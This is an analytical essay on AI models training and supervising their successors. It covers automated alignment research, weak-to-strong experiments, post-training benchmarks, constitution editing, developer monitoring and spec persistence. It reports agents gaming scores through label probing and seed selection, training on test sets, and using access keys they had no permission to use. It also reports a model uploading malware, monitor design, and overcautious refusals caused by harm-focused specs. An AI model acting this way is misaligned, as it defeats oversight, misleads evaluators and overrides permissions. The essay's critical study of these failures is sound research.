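One smaller experiment comes closer to how a developer would use one generation to train the next. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved partway through training. Sonnet 5 was slightly weaker than the other model by one index of capability. The checkpoint had already received some alignment-relevant training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its released models.

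Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. Chen and colleagues rejected any that made one of the faults significantly worse, increased needless refusals or made the model better at noticing that it was being tested. The winning set had about 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after its full training.

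That is a striking result for so little data, but the same audit was used both to pick the winner and to measure it, so the 65% is probably somewhat too high. The audit covered ten known faults, while production training also has to shape everything else about the model. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The templates also left less room for Sonnet 5's own manner and judgement than free-form answers would have, so the experiment reveals little about what a supervisor passes on unintentionally.

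Chen and colleagues name two obstacles to extending such work over several generations. Some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after days of independent work, so each attempt to fix them would take far longer than half an hour. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, even with agents doing the research.

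### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Earlier in 2026, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had given agents the more general problem of how a stronger model can learn from a weak model's labels, some of which are wrong, without also learning the mistakes. The same problem arises in a chain of improving models whenever a learner becomes more capable than its supervisor.

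The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to choose the better of two chat answers. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's score with correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 70% when trained on the teacher's labels, its PGR is 0.5.

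Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. The agents did much better when each began with a different research direction. Chen and colleagues later found no benefit from giving their agents different human ideas, so it isn't clear how much this kind of guidance helps.

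One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.75, shows how a student can filter out its teacher's errors. The method checks whether the teacher gave the same label to examples that the stronger student model represents similarly, and how easily the label can be predicted from the student's representation. The student then trains on the half of the examples that score best on these and two other measures. This relies on the student already understanding the examples better than its teacher does. A copy with the same weights as its supervisor would group the examples in the same way, so it would have much less information for correcting the labels.

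The methods transferred unevenly. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and coding. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on coding. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they got too little information out of the model because they only tried making it choose between two letters.

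### How the agents gamed the measure

The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Some extracted answers by submitting each possible label for one test example, with everything else unchanged, and seeing which scored higher. On coding problems, agents wrote and ran tests to find which solutions worked, bypassing the teacher and student. On math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct.

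In the most extreme case, an agent trained models from many random seeds, picked the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. A trained model did supervise another in this case, but the agent had chosen it for a lucky test score. Repeating this process fits successive models a little more closely to the test each time, even if no single model cheats.

Wen and colleagues predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very low. An ordinary check on unfamiliar data wasn't enough, because shortcuts on mathematics and coding also worked on the harder test questions. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark that the agents never knew about, which is a better safeguard, although the benchmark still has to measure the right thing.

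### How well agents do ordinary post-training

The agents in both studies worked on problems chosen by researchers. *PostTrainBench* (March 2026) measures a simpler skill, which is raising a base model's score on a target benchmark. The agent gets ten hours on one powerful graphics processor and can raise the score however it can. In the original paper, the models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that their developers had post-trained.

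More recent agents do considerably better. The table shows results from *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) for one base model, Qwen3-4B. The average covers seven benchmarks. BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, and Arena-Hard tests answers to difficult open-ended requests.

| Who did the post-training | Average | BFCL | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
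| GPT-5.5 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 93.5 | 13.6 |
| The model's developer | 44.8 | 84.0 | 49.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the distance between the base model and the developer's version. These results come from one paper's own runs on one base model, so the rise from 23.2% may partly reflect the different set of models. The agents' results are also very uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the developer on tool calls, where answers are right or wrong, but scored less than a third as much on open-ended requests. Open-ended requests are closer to what people mean by a model's character.

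Some agents also broke the rules on PostTrainBench. They trained on the test set, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or generated data with access keys they had found but had no permission to use. Doing this raises the score without giving the learner the intended skill.

People have so far improved agents that automate post-training mainly by organising the agents' work, for example with explicit workflows or a shared store of data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead describes a large supply of practice tasks, so that a model can learn to do post-training from records of earlier attempts. If that works, training would also shape a model's habits as a trainer.

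### Models that edit their own principles

All these agents worked toward scores that people had set. Naam (2026), in *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, instead let models edit the documents that define their guiding principles. Naam reports that every model added rules to be more honest and more diligent in protecting people from harm. The models also gave the wellbeing of users and society more weight than that of the company that created them. An interview from the same month, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, refers to "recursive constitutional conventions", which suggests that the editing took several rounds.

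This is mildly encouraging, because a model that wanted weaker principles and saw no reason to hide it could have written them. But the published summary gives no figures, and the result depends heavily on what the models were asked to do. A model asked to improve a list of principles is likely to propose a stricter rule about honesty.

Editing a document also doesn't change the model's weights. For a new rule to change behaviour, someone has to turn it into tasks, a judge has to apply it to answers, and the learner has to learn the intended lesson. The rule can lose its effect at any of these steps. For example, if the model already judges all its answers honest, a stricter honesty rule gives it nothing to learn from. This happened with the spec check in SIGMA's pilot test.

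A rule can also change more of a model's behavior than its author intended. The safety-only spec in the SIGMA experiments made the model less willing to do harmless tasks. If each generation adds another rule about preventing harm and the next learns from the longer list, later models might refuse too much, even though every edit looked responsible. Rewriting the spec would then make the standard follow the learner, with $g$ above zero, even if a frozen model did all the grading.

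Training on a written constitution seems to affect behaviour. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026), researchers split Claude's constitution into 205 rules and found that newer models trained on it broke far fewer of them than older models did. The newer models presumably differed in other ways too, so the constitution may not account for all of the improvement. The newer models still occasionally used fabricated data. Some rules also conflicted. When an operator (a business that builds on the model) told Claude to lie, it had to break either the rule on honesty or the one on following operators.

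Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, says that Claude won't always follow something just because it is in the constitution. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Mythos 5 wrongly convinced itself that it was using a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library, arguably breaking one of the constitution's absolute rules. The rule was clear enough, but the model misunderstood its situation, and a stricter rule against causing harm might not have stopped it.

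A more informative experiment would train one copy on the original document and another on the edited one, using the same tasks and the same unrelated judge for both. Each copy could then edit the document it was trained on. This would show whether the edits change behaviour, and whether the document keeps changing in the same direction in the next round or stabilises.

### Why the models might agree

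Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and some learn from one another's answers. Their developers also want them to behave in similar ways. According to the Harvard Gazette, the documents that Anthropic and Microsoft published in 2026 both prohibit models from deceiving users or facilitating crimes. A model trained toward those norms would naturally suggest similar ones.

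The constitutions themselves add to the overlap. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that Claude's constitution and the discussion of it will end up in the training data of future models, including those from other companies. A rival model that proposes a rule much like one of Claude's could be repeating text from its training data.

If models share errors in this way, consulting more of them adds little. Nobody has measured how strongly their errors correlate when they edit principles. The same problem limits Naam's proposal, in the interview, that people use their AIs to check one another's. This should catch faults peculiar to one model, but not those that come from shared training.

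The points on which developers disagree would make a better test. For instance, Microsoft's code rejects the idea of AI welfare or legal personhood, while Anthropic's constitution says the company is deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status. If models from both companies edited both documents and converged on this question too, shared norms about honesty and harm couldn't explain the agreement, although training on the same texts still might. If each model's edits instead favored its own developer's position, they would mostly reflect its earlier training.

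## What can be observed of developers' own pipelines

Models now write most of the code at Anthropic, and agents run many of the experiments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. People still choose the research goals and decide which models to release. Both companies publish figures on this work, but neither has published what share of character-shaping training its own models supervise. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what a developer asks of a model that trains other models and how its models' behaviour has changed between releases.

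### Figures on code and research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Claude is weaker at deciding what to work on. To test this, Anthropic staff picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time, and the later Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only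 about 20% of the time. The models could therefore often improve on a researcher's mistakes, but these results don't show that they have better judgement overall.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, using a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. The company based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work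 is risky.

OpenAI published its own figures the same month in *Research acceleration*, which announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's agents log 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure measures how long agents run, not how much they accomplish. Three agents that spent all day on a failed idea would count as three workdays. A person still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and agents rarely did high-level planning.

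The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its November 2026 report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stresses that this number is very uncertain.

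Most of that help is assistance to human researchers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR also reviewed the public risk report that Anthropic issued in August and concluded that it "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

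Drift builds up with each generation, so the pace at which developers train new models matters. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026. Nobody outside the company knows whether any of them supervised the next. If each did, and the pace continued, a chain as long as the ten-generation owl experiment would take little more than a year.

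Even perfect figures on how much of its code and research a developer automates wouldn't show who supervises its models' character. A developer whose model writes all the training code may still have people grade every answer for honesty, and one that looks far less automated may leave that grading to its newest model.

### Who supervises character

Anthropic has used feedback from models to train character since Constitutional AI. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company says it uses the document to generate and grade training data. It doesn't specify how much of this work models do, or which models. The grading model could be an older frozen model, the newest release or a copy of the learner, and the one-number model gives quite different long-run results for these arrangements.

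In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to shape the models it helps to develop only in ways that fit its instructions and the intentions of the people it works for. Claude shouldn't steer them toward its own views about what the training should aim for, or try to preserve its own traits in them. If it evaluates other models, including its copies and successors, it should show them no special leniency. It should also keep its work, and the models it helps to build, understandable to people.

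These instructions directly address a model that disagrees with its developers and wants its successor to disagree too. They help much less with a model that sincerely misreads the spec, and they can't prevent subliminal learning, which a supervisor doesn't control. They also depend on the model caring about them. If an earlier Claude graded the training meant to make it care, any error in that grading would affect this safeguard too.

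Some of the auditing is automatic too. Mint reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those transcripts reached people.

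That is one flagged transcript in 2,000. This system looks for dangerous actions by agents and doesn't audit character, and people may be able to usefully read only a small number of serious cases. But software largely determines which cases they see. If the monitors came from the same line of models as the agents, they might consistently miss the same things.

The table sets out what is public about the jobs described at the start, with the research work added.

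| Job | What models do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Their influence on published specs is unclear | Staff write the specs and approve changes |
| Writing tasks and training data | A share that developers haven't published | Choosing what the data should teach |
| Judging answers | Claude judges coding sessions and research suggestions; its share of character grading is unpublished | Setting the criteria, at least in part |
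| Research and engineering | Most of Anthropic's code, and many experiments at both companies | Choosing problems and deciding which results to pursue |
| Auditing and release | Screening agents' actions and transcripts | Reviewing the most serious cases and deciding on release |

OpenAI is explicit about the last row. People there "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", and Fortune (2026) notes how carefully the company stressed this. This power is important, but it comes at the end of the process. A release committee can reject a model that fails its tests, but not a change in character that none of the tests detect.

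Outside evaluators could fill in the missing entries. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed several organisations in the company with access comparable to its employees'. For its November report, METR had access to benchmark scores, computing figures, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The published summary of that access doesn't cover who grades the data used for character, probably because METR was investigating speed.

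### How a written spec can preserve traits

A trait can last for many generations without any model passing it on, because people keep training each new model toward the same document. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers specify for today's models will have a large influence on much more capable future models. The developers don't intend this. OpenAI aims its Model Spec at "0-3 months ahead of the present", and Anthropic notes that its constitution "is likely to change in important ways in the future".

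Changing a spec is difficult, however. The existing text reflects agreement among legal, alignment and training teams, leadership and customers, who would have to negotiate again over a major rewrite. The people who wrote it are probably also attached to it. Developers may have built their training around the current approach, so moving from rules to character, or the reverse, would mean rebuilding much of the pipeline. The company also knows roughly where the current behaviour goes wrong, having seen it in billions of conversations, while a new spec would bring faults that nobody has found yet.

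Customers also make a model's character harder to change. OpenAI found it hard to retire GPT-4o because users were attached to its manner. Businesses build software that assumes a model will refuse certain requests, and they would have to add their own filters if the model stopped refusing. Some of this resistance is useful. If the public knows that models are impartial about the companies that make them, a company that wants a more loyal model can't make the change quietly.

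This makes inheritance hard to observe from outside. Suppose the fifth model in a series refuses the same requests as the first, in much the same tone. It might have learned this from text its predecessors wrote, or developers might have trained all five models toward the same paragraph of a spec. Changing that paragraph would be the obvious test. If the sixth model readily follows the new wording, the spec was maintaining the trait. If the old behaviour persists despite training against it, something in the weights or the data is preserving it.

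Forethought expects both routes to operate. Developers run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the successful reasoning and train later models on it. They choose this reasoning because it solves problems, but it may also carry values. In one experiment Forethought cites, a student model acquired its teacher's intentions even though the researchers had removed every example in which the teacher acted on them. Forethought thinks narrow, noticeable behaviours will still be fairly easy to change, because a developer can write training data to counter them. Broad attitudes and goals could be much harder to change quickly.

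An unchanged spec is a fixed human standard as long as people also control how it is applied, but any mistakes in it persist. Forethought worries most about a period of very fast progress in which each generation designs the next within weeks. The people in charge would be busy with urgent decisions and would probably keep the existing spec by default, so a vastly more capable system could end up with rules written for a chatbot.

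Models might be able to help rewrite the spec, but Forethought gives two reasons to doubt that this would solve the problem. It is much harder to tell whether a spec has improved than whether a training algorithm has. And people who suspected the model was misaligned would have good reason not to let it edit the spec.

Its alternative is to prepare before there is any hurry, by drafting other specs, building training data and tests for them, and trying them on small internal models. For example, Anthropic has said it may later want Claude to defer less to human correction and rely more on its own sense of what is good. The company could train a small model to do this now and see what else changes. That would also be a decent version of the changed-paragraph test.

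### What has changed across releases

The fullest public comparison of releases is encouraging. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, is the source of the 205 rules in Semafor's article. Its researchers also split OpenAI's Model Spec into 197 rules and tested seven models on each spec. They used Petri to pressure the models in multi-turn conversations, ran a second search for simpler failures that Petri misses, and checked the flagged transcripts against the relevant spec.

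| Developer's spec | Older model | Violations | Newer model | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | GPT-4o | 11.7% | GPT-5.2 | 3.6% |

The severity of the worst violation among OpenAI's models also fell, from 10 out of 10 to 7. In most of the remaining failures, models kept up a persona when asked whether they were an AI, took irreversible actions as agents, or invented suspiciously precise figures.

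The audit judged every model in a family against the same text, so a change in the standard can't explain the improvement. This is good evidence against released models steadily drifting from the published specs. It is weaker evidence about why they improved, because the researchers say they can't separate the effect of training on the spec from better post-training in general, or from models getting better at recognising tests. Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, before Anthropic published the current constitution, so the comparison may partly measure how well a model follows a document it never trained on.

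Later events don't all fit the trend. In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. So a newer model can be worse in an important respect, or at least not good enough for what it can now do. Human control over the release also had a real effect.

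The episode shows a problem with judging inheritance from public models. If developers withhold the models that turn out badly, the released series will look smoother than the internal one. A withheld model could still write code or training data inside the company without outsiders knowing.

Anthropic's own risk rating rose from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Opus 5.5. This doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 5.5 has a worse character. A more capable model with the same tendencies could do more damage, or Anthropic may have become less sure of its evidence. These ratings are also open to dispute. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and didn't think it adequately supported the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low for models up to Opus 4.6.

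None of this shows what supervision by models contributed, because a developer may change the pretraining data, the post-training methods, the spec, the judges and the tests between any two releases. An audit can show the same improvement whether the model's supervision helped or hurt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better data alone would have cut violations from 15% to 1%, but errors in the model's grading added one point back. The audit would show 2%. It would also show 2% if better data alone would have cut violations only to 5% and good grading by the model removed another three points.

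To separate the two, a developer would need to train two branches from one model, using the same tasks, spec and training method. People would judge the answers in one branch, and each generation's newest model would judge them in the other. After several generations, an unrelated auditor would test both branches, including any model too poor to release. Anthropic and OpenAI could each afford to do this at a modest scale, but neither has published such a comparison.

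### Whether to hand alignment work to models

Developers are planning to rely more on models for alignment before that evidence exists. Their main argument is that if AI makes capability research much faster while alignment research stays at a human pace, the gap between what models can do and what people can control will keep growing. Joe Carlsmith, who works on Claude's constitution at Anthropic, therefore considers automating alignment research crucial, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. OpenAI gives a similar reason for building an automated researcher but admits that it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

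Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, makes a more limited case. He doesn't think anyone is ready to align systems much smarter than people, but he thinks it would be much easier to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves. That model, he argues, could then work on the harder problem. He also sees frontier models becoming more aligned with each iteration, which the ICML audit supports, at least up to early 2026. But he accepts that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman.

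Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, gives that record much less weight. He argues that good behaviour in a chatbot or other limited assistant is very little evidence about how a more capable system would behave when working independently. He also worries that models will make honest mistakes. They tend to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they are, and they are more convincing than accurate. As models improve, people will find these mistakes harder to notice.

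Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, argues that reinforcement learning penalises a model for drawing attention to faults in its work, because an answer that admits a fault scores lower. A model trained this way would make a poor alignment researcher even if it had no hidden aims. Asking the model directly may still reveal some of the faults. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 found serious problems that it had not mentioned but identified at once when asked about them. A second copy that only looks for faults might catch many of these, though not any in a blind spot it shares with the first.

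Transformer's main concern is what happens when the next model learns from this one. An instruction to check work carefully could gradually turn into a habit of making work look carefully checked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warns that today's rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood. It also considers the opposite possible, with models aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they can't.

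Much of the disagreement is about whether people can check alignment research without redoing it. The automated researchers did well when people supplied the benchmarks and kept one secret. Delegating that sort of work seems reasonable even to a cautious developer, since a bad method will usually fail the hidden test. The case for delegating decisions about what honesty requires in a new situation, or whether a successor's values are good enough, is much weaker because nobody has a hidden test for those. A developer that wants to hand over such decisions needs a way to measure whether the model can be trusted with them, but finding one is among the problems the developer hopes the model will solve.
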